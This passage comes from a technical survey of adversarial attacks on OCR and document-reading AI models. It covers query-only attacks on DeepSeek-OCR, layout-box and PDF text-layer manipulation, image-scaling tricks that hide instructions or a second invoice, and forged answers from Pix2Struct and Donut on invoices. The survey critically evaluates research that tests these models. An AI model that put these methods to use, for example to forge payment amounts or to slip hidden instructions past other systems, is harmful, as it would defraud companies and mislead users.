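Sun and colleagues tried to solve both problems in August 2026. They attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that represents a page of several thousand text tokens with a few hundred visual tokens. The model's weights are public, but they treated it as an online service, sending it JPEG images and using only the text it returned.

They turn that text into a number by measuring its similarity to another string:

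$$\rho(a, b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|},$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the strings and $M$ is the total length of their matching blocks. To find the blocks, the algorithm takes the longest run of characters that both strings contain, then does the same with the text to the left and right of it. For "PAY 100" and "PAY 900", the longest run is "PAY " with its space, which has four characters. The remaining match is "00", so $M$ is 6 and the ratio is 12/14, or about 0.86. The payment is now nine times as large, but the score has barely moved. On a page of 4,000 characters, the same error would leave the ratio at 0.99975.

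An untargeted attack lowers the similarity $\rho$ between the new output and the original one. A targeted attack lowers $1 - \rho(f(x'), y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the page of text the attacker wants. If $y_t$ differs from the original in one digit out of 4,000 characters, this loss starts at 0.00025. Changing that digit to the desired one would lower the loss no more than an error elsewhere would raise it, so the loss does very little to guide the attack.

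To find out how to change the pixels, the attack tries random patterns. Each pattern $u_i$ contains one random number for every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution. The attack adds a little of the pattern to the current image, subtracts the same amount from another copy, and has the model read both. With $q$ patterns, the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x' + h u_i) - L(x' - h u_i)}{2h}\, u_i,$$

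where $L$ is the loss and $h$ is the strength of the pattern. Suppose the similarity is 0.97 with the pattern added and 0.99 with it subtracted. Adding the pattern does more damage, so the attack moves the image in that direction. If both copies give the same text, the pattern contributes nothing. The strength $h$ therefore has to be large enough to survive rounding and JPEG compression, and the values that Sun and colleagues considered go up to 4 grey levels.

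Testing every pixel value separately in a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would take about 6 million queries per step. Sun and colleagues use four patterns, which take eight queries whatever the size of the image, but the estimate becomes less accurate as the image gets larger. With four random patterns and 3 million pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient would be about $\sqrt{4/3{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.001, where 1 means the direction is exactly right, even if the similarity varied smoothly.

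The attack then updates the image with Adam, a standard optimiser that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step for each pixel:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\left(x' - \eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varsigma}\right).$$

Here $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the estimated gradients and of their squares, and $\varsigma$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As in PGD, the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back within the budget. The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.03, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Adam's first step moves each pixel by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. This is 7.65 of the 8 grey levels that the main budget allows, so the attack uses almost its whole budget after one very rough estimate of the direction.

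Each of the 20 rounds takes eight queries for the patterns and one to check the updated image. With one more for the clean page, the total is 1 + 20 × 9 = 181 queries, far fewer than the attack on cheques, which took about 10,000.

In the untargeted runs, none of the nine English test pages that Sun and colleagues completed reached the success threshold, a similarity of 0.05 or less. With so few pages, the true success rate could still be as high as about 28% (95% confidence limit). The targeted runs on Chinese pages didn't change the output at all.

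The attacks had more effect on two of DeepSeek's own demonstration pages, which were left out of the count. On one, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model kept repeating the same text, along with pieces of its own prompt. The similarity fell to 0.057, meaning only about 1,000 characters still matched the original transcription, but even this page narrowly missed the threshold. On the other, the attack was meant to produce a particular phrase. The output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters, and the phrase never appeared.

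It isn't clear that the search caused these failures, because random noise of the same strength might also have sent the model into a loop. Sun and colleagues planned to compare their attack with random noise, blur and JPEG compression, and to run the model on the clean page ten times to see how much its output varies by itself, but they had not finished these controls.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio measures changes in wording, not meaning, so an attack that changed only the amounts in a contract would count as a failure.

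Sun and colleagues describe their attack as the first on a generative OCR vision-language model that uses only the decoded string. Earlier attacks on smaller models also used only the output. *When Vision Fails* searched for accents using the edit distance of TrOCR's output, and Yoshida and colleagues used only the LaTeX from pix2tex. Both had far fewer options to search, a handful of accents in the first and up to 25 pixels in the second. This and their shorter texts may partly explain why they caused more errors. Sun and colleagues suggest searching a smaller space as a next step.

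### Assignments that resist machines

Teachers might want a machine to misread a page. *AIRRI* (October 2026) describes a system that turns assignments into images meant to be readable by students but not by OCR software. A student could still type out the text and give it to a chatbot, but this would take more effort than sending a screenshot.

The system mainly uses ordinary visual changes, which need no queries. It spreads out the letters and words, makes some letters fainter and lays stripes over the page. The researchers tested this combination on nine university assignments in English and history, and on school reading passages. The table shows the CER before and after these changes.

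| OCR engine | Assignments, clean | Assignments, protected | Passages, clean | Passages, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 6.9% | 55.9% | 7.3% | 81.1% |
| Tesseract | 2.3% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 38.8% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% | 48.1% | 0.8% | 90.4% |

The protection affected the engines very differently on the two sets. An error rate of exactly 100% probably means that Tesseract returned no text for the assignments, as it did for the noisy images in Song and Shmatikov's experiments. On the reading passages, Tesseract got 38.8% of the characters wrong but 99.9% of the words, which the wider letter spacing could explain. The researchers removed all spaces before calculating the CER but not before counting words, so an output of "h i s t o r y" would have no character errors but count as a wrong word, even though a chatbot could probably read it easily.

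Stripes alone raised the CER by an average of 35.9 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for uneven letter opacity and 4.0 for specks of noise. Four experts on typography, design and cognitive psychology found vertical stripes readable but diagonal ones unreadable. The combination in the table caused high error rates, but its stripes were at an angle of 25 degrees, so it may also be much harder for people to read. The researchers have not yet tested reading speed or comprehension.

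In July 2026, they also gave the extracted text to ChatGPT in its Instant mode (they don't report the model version) and scored its answers to the nine assignments out of 18 points. With EasyOCR's text from the protected pages, which had a CER above 50%, ChatGPT still earned 14 points, compared with 17 for the clean pages. With GOT-OCR2's text, it earned 10 instead of 16, and with Tesseract's it earned none. An essay question can still be understood with many misspellings, but errors would probably matter more in a maths problem, where one wrong digit changes the answer. They also didn't test an easier option for the student, which is to upload the screenshot to ChatGPT and let it read the image itself.

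### Why lines and pages gave different results

*AIRRI* also tests three decision-based attacks. RayS assigns a plus or minus to every pixel and uses a binary search to find how far the pixels must move in those directions before the output changes. It then reverses the signs in one block of the image, keeps the new signs if a smaller change is now enough, and moves on to smaller blocks. ADBA compares two directions at the same distance. If only one changes the output, ADBA keeps it without working out the exact distance for either, which saves queries. SurFree searches along circular paths for a smaller $L_2$ change, but its changes exceeded the limit at every budget, so *AIRRI* reports no error rates for it.

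The researchers attacked only selected lines of each document. They then ran OCR on those lines alone and on the whole page. These are the CERs for ADBA on the assignments:

| OCR engine | Lines, 8/255 | Lines, 32/255 | Lines, 64/255 | Full page, 32/255 | Full page, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 4.4% | 6.3% | 49.8% | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Tesseract | 4.7% | 6.7% | 48.6% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
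| GOT-OCR2 | 19.8% | 21.4% | 57.9% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

ADBA had little effect until the budget reached 64/255, a quarter of the range from black to white. RayS was weaker, with CERs of 11% to 26% on the lines at that budget. *AIRRI* attributes the difference to ADBA's more efficient search. RayS also stops once a change within the budget alters the output, even if only one character is wrong. *AIRRI* reports no control with random noise at the same budgets, so some of the jump at 64/255 may come from the size of the change alone.

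The error differs between lines and pages mostly because the page figures also average in text that was not attacked. Between 32/255 and 64/255, the error rose by 37 to 44 percentage points on the attacked lines and by 1.7 to 2.4 points on the full pages. For each engine, the increase on the pages was about 5% of the increase on the lines. This would be expected if the attacked lines contained about 5% of the text and the engines read them as badly on the page as they did separately.

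The assignments provide little evidence for *AIRRI*'s explanation that GOT-OCR2 uses the rest of the page to work out damaged text, since its error on them rose almost as much as the averaging predicts. The reading passages provide more evidence, because GOT-OCR2's full-page CER stayed at 0.0% at the largest budget while the other two engines' CERs rose by about 1.7 points. Context could explain this difference, but so could any shrinking of the page before the model reads it, since that would blur the noise.

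According to *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), the knowledge of language that helps vision-language models read may also introduce errors by leading them to silently rewrite imperfect text.

The full-page figures can't be compared with the earlier clean ones. GOT-OCR2 had a CER of 30.7% on the unaltered assignments but 0.0% after a weak attack. Noise is unlikely to have removed all its errors, so the two experiments probably used different page images or reference texts.

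Both attacks often needed thousands of queries, while stripes and spacing need none. The researchers therefore recommend these visual changes for everyday assignments and suggest reserving the attacks for especially valuable material.

### Protective backgrounds

In *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop people from extracting the text of paid articles from screenshots. To avoid computing a new change for every page, they made one small grey pattern that a website can repeat behind any text. The pattern leaves the letters unchanged, and because it repeats, a screenshot of any part of the page contains it.

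The researchers had no access to the pirate's OCR software, so they optimised the pattern on a stand-in, the text detector CRAFT. A text detector finds the regions of an image that contain text before a recogniser reads them, so any text it misses is never read. They used gradients from CRAFT to adjust the pattern to lower the predicted probability of text, averaged over batches of 100 screenshots. Random changes of scale during optimisation helped the pattern work with different font sizes and survive resizing.

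The best version measured 30 by 30 pixels and darkened the background by an average of 9% of the full range. CRAFT then found only 3.9% as much of the text as before. That figure rose to 20.9% after strong JPEG compression and to about 29% after shrinking the image to 60% of its size.

Other detectors found more. EasyOCR's detector found 37% as much text as before, PSENet found 55%, and DBNet found 83%. But DBNet also marked so many blank areas as text that its precision fell to 23% of its original level. The recogniser may turn those areas into nonsense mixed in with the article, which could still frustrate a pirate.

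*ProTegO* (2023) tried to make such backgrounds less visible. It alternates two complementary patterns on the screen, which the eye blends together. A screenshot captures only one of them, and that pattern interferes with the OCR. The patterns work on text in general and don't have to be recomputed for each page. However, averaging several screenshots might cancel them out.

### Tests on commercial systems

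Researchers have tried protective changes on many commercial products, often without reporting the version or the error rate. *ProTegO* reports that its backgrounds worked on OCR services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu, Apple and Xiaomi. In examples shown by Deng and colleagues, Alibaba's and Baidu's services located most of the characters correctly despite the pattern but made many spelling errors, and Baidu's also read blank areas as text. These tests used services from 2023, and the companies may have replaced the models since.

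Other tests rely on transfer. The formula images that Yoshida and colleagues made to attack pix2tex also caused errors in ChatGPT, then running GPT-4. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, optimised watermarks transferred well between some related open models but poorly between models with different designs. The paper did not test transfer to any commercial model.

Newer chatbots seem to cope well with distortions that nobody has optimised to fool them. Distorted text was once the usual way for websites to tell people from programs, in tests called CAPTCHAs. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have little trouble with these tests.

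*Legibility vs. Extractability* (Nguyen, Tran and Huynh, 2026) tested special fonts, shifting colours, moving lines and blur on ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini. It doesn't name the model versions, but the work was presented in July 2025, so the results apply to models from that time or earlier. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini read the two milder fonts almost perfectly, while ChatGPT got only 15% to 20% of the characters right. Other results are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent. For moving lines, ChatGPT's accuracy is about 0% in the table, but all four chatbots are at around 90% in the text.

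Only the blur defeated all four, reducing their accuracy to about 5%. It hides everything except a small area around the mouse cursor, so a person couldn't read most of the text in a screenshot either. The image is therefore not an adversarial example. Nguyen and colleagues expect the method to keep working as OCR improves, because a single screenshot never contains the whole text. A student could get around this by recording the screen while moving the cursor over the page, then combining the sharp parts.

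*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested named model versions on questions about images containing text, first with clean images and then under a fixed set of visual perturbations. Gemini-3-Flash answered 80.8% of the clean questions correctly, GPT-5.2 answered 74.7% and GPT-5.1 answered 60.5%. On the robustness index used to rank the models, they scored 0.900, 0.815 and 0.808. The small gap between the two GPT models on this index could be due to chance, but Gemini's lead over them is clear. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.832, slightly above both GPT models. A string-only attack would search for the changes that most damage a particular model's output, so these scores are at best an optimistic guide to how well the models would withstand it.

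## Attacks on models that extract fields and answer questions

A company that pays invoices automatically needs only a few facts from each page, such as the supplier's name and the amount due. An attacker needs to change only one of these facts and can leave the rest of the text alone. The method of attack depends on whether the model works from the output of an OCR engine or reads the image itself.

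### Separate budgets for boxes, text and pixels

In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) changed the words, bounding boxes and page images given to layout models, separately and in combination. Most of their tests use LayoutLMv3.

They replaced a tenth of the characters in the text at random, without inserting or deleting any. This amounts to a CER of 10%, so it imitates a poor OCR engine. To change the pixels, they moved the part of the image inside a box along with the box, and in some tests they added one of 12 distortions, such as blur or shadow. The budget for the boxes is a minimum overlap between the original box $B$ and the altered box $\tilde B$:

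$$\text{IoU}(B, \tilde B) = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap \tilde B)}{\text{area}(B \cup \tilde B)} \ge \tau, \qquad \tau \in \{0.9,\ 0.75,\ 0.6\}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that slides sideways by a fraction $s$ of its length has an IoU of $(1-s)/(1+s)$ with its old position. If the IoU must stay at or above 0.6, the box can move by up to a quarter of its length, which is 20 pixels for an 80-pixel word and 100 pixels for a 400-pixel line.

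The simplest attack shifts each box in a random direction or slightly changes its size. To find more harmful changes, an attacker would want the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each coordinate. But layout models look up a learned vector for each whole-number coordinate, as they do for each word. They have no vectors for values between 100 and 101, for example, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the coordinates.

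Nguyen Tien and Le get around this with a second, smaller network. It takes a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the layout model, and predicts the centre, width and height of the token's box. They train this box predictor on unaltered documents. PGD can then adjust the embeddings, which vary smoothly, and the predictor turns the result back into boxes. The attack raises

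$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[1 - \text{IoU}(\hat B, \tilde B)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the layout model's loss on the correct labels, $\hat B$ is the set of boxes predicted from the clean embeddings, and $\tilde B$ is the set predicted from the altered ones. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages large moves. The attack takes ten steps and pulls the boxes back within the overlap limit after each one. Of the ten resulting sets of boxes, it keeps the one with the highest $L_{\text{task}}$.

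Even in the tests labelled PGD, the gradient guides only the changes to the boxes. The text changes are random, and the pixel changes follow from the box changes.

This works only if the box predictor is accurate. For lines of text, the predicted boxes had an average IoU with the true ones of 0.89 to 0.95 in LayoutLMv3, depending on the dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.73 in the older LayoutLMv2. Nguyen Tien and Le therefore made all their optimised boxes with LayoutLMv3 and used them in transfer attacks on the other models.

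### What optimisation adds

The FUNSD dataset consists of 199 scanned forms, in which the model has to label groups of words as questions, answers or headers. CORD and SROIE consist of receipts. The F1 score penalises both missed and false fields, using the same formula as CDM with fields in place of symbols. The table shows how many points LayoutLMv3's F1 lost when each box surrounded a whole line and the IoU limit was 0.6. Each cell gives the loss from random boxes first, then the loss from optimised ones.

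| What changes | FUNSD | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.94 / 13.32 | 1.28 / 4.77 | 0.46 / 5.59 |
| Boxes and pixels | 16.24 / 13.24 | 3.14 / 4.99 | 0.29 / 6.34 |
| Boxes and pixels, with a distortion | 17.80 / 14.38 | 3.14 / 5.24 | 0.39 / 6.40 |
| Text only | 7.31 | 7.13 | 20.78 |
| Boxes and text | 16.55 / 22.78 | 11.67 / 11.80 | 23.02 / 26.12 |
| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.91 / 29.18 | 13.23 / 18.37 | 23.42 / 28.18 |

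On FUNSD, optimised box shifts do over 5 points more damage than random ones when nothing else changes, but only 0.27 points more when the text and pixels change too. When only the pixels moved with the boxes, random shifts did more damage than optimised ones, although Nguyen Tien and Le write that PGD beats random shifts in every model they investigated. An attacker with no access to the model could therefore do nearly as much harm on these forms by disturbing the boxes, text and pixels together. On the receipts, optimisation still adds about 5 points to the full attack.

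Optimisation also matters more when the boxes surround single words. Nguyen Tien and Le report only the difference between the drops in score for lines and words, so the figures for words here are calculated from that difference and the drops for lines. With all three inputs changed on FUNSD, moving word boxes randomly lowered the score by 7.5 points, while optimising the moves lowered it by 15.7. Random moves of word boxes lowered the score by only 0.3 points when the other inputs were unchanged. A short box can't move far under the same overlap limit, so the direction of the move has to be well chosen.

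A stricter limit seems to support this. With an IoU of at least 0.9, random line boxes lowered the score on FUNSD by 0.54 points and optimised ones by 6.50. However, loosening the limit to 0.75 increased the drop from optimised boxes only to 6.60, so some of it may come from the predictor's mistakes. Its boxes for unaltered FUNSD lines had an average IoU of only 0.89 with the true ones. On CORD, where the predictor was more accurate, the optimised boxes lowered the score by only 0.51 points under the strictest limit. Running LayoutLMv3 on the predictor's boxes for clean documents would show whether its mistakes contribute to the drop, but Nguyen Tien and Le report no such test. The random attack also appears to use a single draw, while PGD keeps the best of ten candidates.

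FUNSD may also exaggerate how much boxes matter. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that all the words in a FUNSD field have the same coordinates. A model can therefore find where a field begins and ends by checking whether neighbouring boxes are identical. They revised the dataset so that boxes follow single rows of text, as an OCR engine's would, and no longer coincide with the fields. LayoutLMv3's F1 fell from 90.85 to 82.30.

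Similarly, *ReLayout* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared words grouped by hand with the lines that Microsoft's OCR service finds. With Microsoft's lines, LayoutLMv3 scored 8.7 points lower on FUNSD and 1.9 points lower on CORD. The random box attack lowered scores by 7.9 and 1.3 points. A company that uses an ordinary OCR engine may therefore already see a drop of this size without any attacker.

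Errors in the text did far more harm to question answering. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, randomly moving boxes lowered LayoutLMv3's ANLS by only 0.1 points, while randomly changing characters lowered it by 34.5. ANLS gives partial credit, and a model that still picked the right words would lose only about a tenth of its score, so LayoutLMv3 must often have picked the wrong words as well. Using the search from *When Vision Fails* to choose combining marks did more harm than random characters, lowering F1 by 16.75 points on FUNSD and 22.35 on CORD.

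The effect on other models varied widely. With all three inputs changed on FUNSD, LayoutLMv2 lost 40.8 points with random boxes and 55.5 with boxes optimised on LayoutLMv3. ERNIE-Layout, another layout model, lost 4.5 and 6.7 points respectively. GPT-4.1 mini, which received the words and boxes as text, lost 1.9 and 3.4, even though a tenth of the characters were wrong. Its losses may have been small because large language models are trained on text that contains many misspellings.

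### Who could move a box?

Nguyen Tien and Le feed the altered boxes directly into the model, but in a working system the boxes come from the OCR engine. Someone who can edit that engine's output can simply change "4400.00" to "400.00" without using gradients. An attacker who controls only the image would have to make the engine misplace its boxes, a harder attack that Nguyen Tien and Le did not try.

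Someone who creates a PDF has more control, because the file can contain digital text with its own coordinates, and some services read this text instead of the page image. Google Cloud's *Enterprise Document OCR* has an option to use embedded text where the file has any, apply optical recognition to the rest and merge the results. Many scanned pages also have an invisible layer of text over the image to make them searchable. Whoever makes the file chooses the words in this layer and their positions.

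*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes 25 ways to make the text extracted from a PDF differ from the visible page. One is to edit the table in a PDF font that translates character codes into text. PDF viewers ignore this table when they draw the page, so a letter that looks like "R" can be extracted as "A". Another uses an accessibility feature to make some programs extract "FRAUD" where the page shows "SAFE". Text in columns can also be extracted in the wrong order, because the order of the words in the file need not match their order on the page. Liu and Ming tested seven commercial language-model services, and each was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the methods.

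An attacker with this much control can write the false amount directly, which is simpler than moving a box. The box attacks are therefore more useful for measuring how much layout models depend on accurate positions than for committing fraud.

A system can block this route by ignoring the embedded text. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested PDFs with altered fonts on six platforms and found that most systems relying on text extraction were vulnerable, while those that ran OCR on the rendered page were robust. They recommend the OCR approach, but the page image can itself be adversarial.

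### From the answer back to the original file

*Counterfeit Answers* describes attacks on Pix2Struct (282 million parameters) and Donut (176 million), two models that answer questions about a page without an OCR engine. The attacker creates the document, such as a supplier sending an invoice. They have full access to the model and know exactly which question it will receive, for example because the recipient's software always sends the same prompt.

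Before Pix2Struct or Donut receives a page, software resizes it and standardises its brightness values. Pix2Struct's software draws the question as a header on the image, while Donut receives the question as text. Pix2Struct's software keeps the page's proportions, cuts the page into patches, and standardises each image using that image's own mean and standard deviation. Donut's software fits the page onto a canvas of fixed size, adds padding, and standardises every image with the same fixed values.

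The standard code for these steps doesn't pass gradients back, so an attacker could compute how to change the resized image but not the file they will send. The researchers rewrote every step so that gradients pass through it. Suppose the resizing averages each block of four pixels. Each original pixel then has a weight of one quarter and receives a quarter of the gradient. To raise the average by 8 grey levels, the attacker can raise all four pixels by 8 or just one by 32. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8 allows only the first option, so the attack has to coordinate neighbouring pixels. For Pix2Struct, the attack also has to leave out the header, because the model's own software adds it after the attacker has sent the file.

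The researchers used the rewritten preprocessing only to compute the attack, which rounded the pixels to whole grey levels after each step. They then saved the final images and tested them on the unmodified public models, so an attack could not count as a success if rounding or the real preprocessing erased its changes.

The attacks on Pix2Struct used the models' normal training loss, the negative log probability of the target answer. On Donut, this loss stopped improving before the target appeared, so the attacks used a new loss based on the decoder's raw scores. It takes the gap between each target token's score and the highest score at that position, and averages these gaps over the target's tokens. Beerens and Higham used essentially the same function on TrOCR, but summed the gaps instead of averaging them.

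Suppose the target has two tokens, and only two candidates have any real chance at each position. The first target token leads its rival 0.6 to 0.4 in probability, and the second trails 0.3 to 0.7. The normal loss is $-\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.3$, or 0.51 + 1.20, so 30% of it comes from a token that is already right. The new loss is 0 for the first token and $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, for the second, so the attack optimizes only the token that is still wrong. The drawback is that the attack stops optimizing a token as soon as it leads by any margin.

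The attack can change the whole page or only a patch that might pass for a stamp or logo. The optimisation keeps each pixel's value between two bounds, normally 0 and 255. To confine the attack to a patch, the researchers set both bounds to the original value for every pixel outside it. In their tests, the patch is a square in the bottom-right corner, with sides 15% of the length of the page's shorter side. It covers about 1.6% of an A4 page.

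Commercial services don't publish their preprocessing, but outsiders can sometimes work it out. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the cells in a 6-by-6 grid of coloured squares and varied the squares' size. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches of fixed size. When the squares line up with the patches, their borders fall between patches, and the model has trouble detecting them. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped whenever the squares' width was a multiple of 14 pixels, which indicated patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

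GPT-4o showed no such pattern at first, because it resized every image to a fixed size. Hu and colleagues added blank margins to keep the whole image at a chosen width $L$. If the model resizes the image to width $S$ and uses patches of width $P$, accuracy should drop at multiples of

$$T(L) = \frac{P L}{S}.$$

At a width of 448 pixels, the drops came every 14 pixels, so $S/P$ is 448/14, or 32. A further test compared the answers for images resized in advance to several candidate sizes. It suggested a size of 512 pixels, which gives patches of 16 by 16 pixels. One sweep over about 40 sizes of square, with about 200 images of each, costs roughly \$10 to \$50. Testing GPT-4o took several sweeps.

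Hu and colleagues then used these preprocessing details in transferred attacks on photographs, with a limit of 8 grey levels, but did not test documents. The share of images that the models assigned to the attacker's chosen class rose from 78.5% to 86.5% for GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% for Claude 3.7. Knowing the preprocessing therefore helped, but the choice of model made a much bigger difference.

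### Attacking the resizing itself

Attackers can also target the resizing step. An image-scaling attack uses an image that looks like one picture at full size and turns into another when software shrinks it. According to *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), the shrunken image must be close to the attacker's target for the attack to succeed, and people must not be able to tell the full-size image from the original.

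An attacker can hide one invoice inside another because many scaling methods ignore most of an image's pixels. For example, a program might shrink a page to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. The attacker can replace the pixels that will be kept with those of a different invoice and leave the other 15 in each block unchanged. A person sees the original page with some faint dots, while the model receives only the other invoice.

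The model correctly reads the downscaled image it receives, so the attacker needs no gradients and no knowledge of the model. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) stresses this independence and names area scaling as a possible defence. Area scaling averages all 16 pixels in a block with equal weight, so the attacker would have to change the block's average brightness, which people could see. Document-reading systems also tend to keep pages large so that small print stays legible, which leaves fewer ignored pixels to exploit.

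Scaling attacks still work on some recent systems. *Chameleon* (2025) uses one to hide instructions in images and reports a success rate of 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, made pairs of images that look different to people but reach the model as identical data. Resizing software computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, often with whole-number weights, so some changes cancel out exactly. With weights of 1, 2 and 1, for example, raising the first pixel by 20 and lowering the second by 10 leaves the sum unchanged. Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed such pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined, and proved that their method can't do so for the other three. They wanted to test whether models detect when an image lacks the necessary evidence, but a forger could use the same effect to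 add a visible mark to a page that would be missing from the model's input. Averaging whole blocks of pixels doesn't prevent this, because changes can cancel out within a block.

### Results on 1,000 invoices

*Counterfeit Answers* tested its attack on 1,000 real invoices, each with five questions. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the chosen answer to one question. Budgets are in grey levels out of 255.

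| Model | Area changed | Budget | Steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | whole page | 8 | 20 | nearly 100% |
| Pix2Struct | corner patch | 96 | 25 | nearly 100% |
| Donut | whole page | 32 | 100 | just under 80% |
| Donut | corner patch | 96 | 100 | below 20% |

The patch worked on Pix2Struct even though it sat in a corner, where it would rarely cover the text that the question was about. A fake stamp or logo could therefore change Pix2Struct's answer without touching the relevant words. Donut was much harder to attack this way, possibly because its encoder mainly compares neighbouring parts of the image, while Pix2Struct's compares every part with every other from the first layer on.

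*Counterfeit Answers* describes its changes to whole pages as imperceptible. That is plausible for a budget of 8 grey levels, but less so for 32, which can darken a white page from 255 to 223. The patch can darken it to 159, a medium grey, so the patch has to look like part of the page's design to go unnoticed. *Counterfeit Answers* reports no test with human viewers.

The target answers were also less dangerous than a false amount. The attack took them in order from a fixed list: "No Answer", "Unclear", "Retry", "Try later" and "I won't tell you". An attack on a single question therefore always aimed for "No Answer", and a payment program that received this reply would probably stop or ask a person for help. The researchers write that the method extends to any string, including amounts, and illustrate this with a synthetic invoice, but the success rates don't measure how often it would produce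 a particular sum.

When the attack targeted several questions on the same invoice, it counted as successful only if every answer matched its target. The success rate fell gradually on Pix2Struct as the number of questions rose, but on Donut it was already close to zero with two. Some decline is expected, since an attack with an independent 80% chance of success on each answer would succeed 64% of the time with two questions and 33% of the time with five. The much steeper drop on Donut suggests that the two targets require conflicting changes to the same pixels. Donut's answers still partly resembled the targets, so some of these failures may have been near misses.

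In the untargeted version, which the researchers call "Denial of Answer", any wrong answer counts as a success. A single gradient step caused many errors. With a step size of 2, that step would change each pixel by at most 2 grey levels, assuming the attack starts from the original page and uses only the sign of the gradient. Changing only the corner patch worked about as well as changing the whole page, even on Donut.

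These untargeted rates are hard to interpret because both models did poorly on the clean invoices. Pix2Struct's ANLS was 51.27% and Donut's was 41.14%. Every exactly correct answer scores 100%, so at least about 49% of Pix2Struct's answers and 59% of Donut's were not exactly correct. The paper counts an untargeted attack as successful if the answer differs from the true one by even one character, so those answers would count as successes without any attack. The targeted results don't have this problem, since neither model would normally answer "No Answer" to a question about an invoice.

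Answers to questions the attack didn't target mostly stayed the same. The paper defines "collateral damage" as the share of these answers that were wrong, and reports that it was low. That can't be right as defined, because at least 49% of these answers were already wrong before the attack. The researchers may have counted only answers that changed. The ANLS for these questions also barely changed, which is clearer evidence that the attack had little effect on them.

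This precision helps a forger, because a company that checks the supplier's name and the date would find nothing wrong, but it hinders anyone who wants to make the whole document unreadable. The researchers thought an attack averaged over several questions might also work on new ones, but it didn't.

### Unknown questions and newer models

An attacker who doesn't know the question may still succeed if many questions share one target answer. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to protect photographs by making a model answer "Unknown" to questions about private matters, such as a person's age, while still answering harmless ones. They attacked BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, with a budget of 16 grey levels, and optimised each image on only 20% of the private questions and 5% of the harmless ones. When asked all the questions, the model answered "Unknown" to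 93.0% of the private ones and kept its original answer, or one very close to it, for 92.4% of the harmless ones.

*Counterfeit Answers* used at most five questions and gave each its own target, which may be why its attacks didn't generalise. A forger could try to combine the two approaches by optimising a single false amount over many ways of asking for the total. *Counterfeit Answers* suggests averaging over different wordings of a question as future work. It is unclear whether the attack still works after even a small change to the prompt.

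Full access to the model is a stronger assumption. *Counterfeit Answers* reports no transfer tests, and results from photographs suggest that such attacks transfer poorly. When Bai and colleagues gave their images to InstructBLIP, a close relative of BLIP-2, the answer to a private question changed 53.8% of the time but became "Unknown" only 9.6% of the time. On LLaVA-1.5, which has a different design, only 10.4% of these answers changed.

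Perturbations that aren't made for a particular page also tend to disrupt answers without controlling them. *VisInject* (2026) reports a test of a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on any image, intended to make DeepSeek-VL produce the phrase "tell me your card number". On a scanned shipping bill, the model never produced the phrase, but it called the bill a payment receipt and invented details such as an account number and a bank. Such an answer could still mislead a user, but an attacker could not have chosen which account it named.

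Companies that adopt document extraction today are also unlikely to choose Pix2Struct or Donut. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares models that extract the payee, amount, date and bank from cheques, leaves out Pix2Struct, Donut and LayoutLMv3. It notes that recent work on extraction compares vision-language models with one another instead. These models are also far more accurate. On DocVQA, Pix2Struct scores 72.1% and Donut 67.5%, while *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* reports clean scores of about 93% for Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and 92% for InternVL2.5 (8 billion).

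A model that is more accurate on clean pages isn't necessarily harder to attack. Pix2Struct was the more accurate of the two older models, but fooling it took only a quarter of the budget and a fifth of the steps used on Donut. The watermark attack in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* also caused many wrong answers in both newer models. It computed the changes without using any questions, but it needed access to the models' vision encoders.

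## Attacks on systems that convert whole pages

Unlike a model that answers one question about a page, a page parser has to convert everything on it into a file, usually in Markdown or HTML, that other programs can search or pass to a language model. Many parsers first locate the text, tables and formulas and only then read them. An attacker can therefore remove text from the output of these parsers by making the first step miss it, without making the text any harder to read.

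### How a parser divides a page

The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a layout analyser draws a box around each region and labels it as text, a table, a formula or a figure. The parser sends each region to a recogniser for that kind of content. Some parsers then use another module to put the results in reading order.

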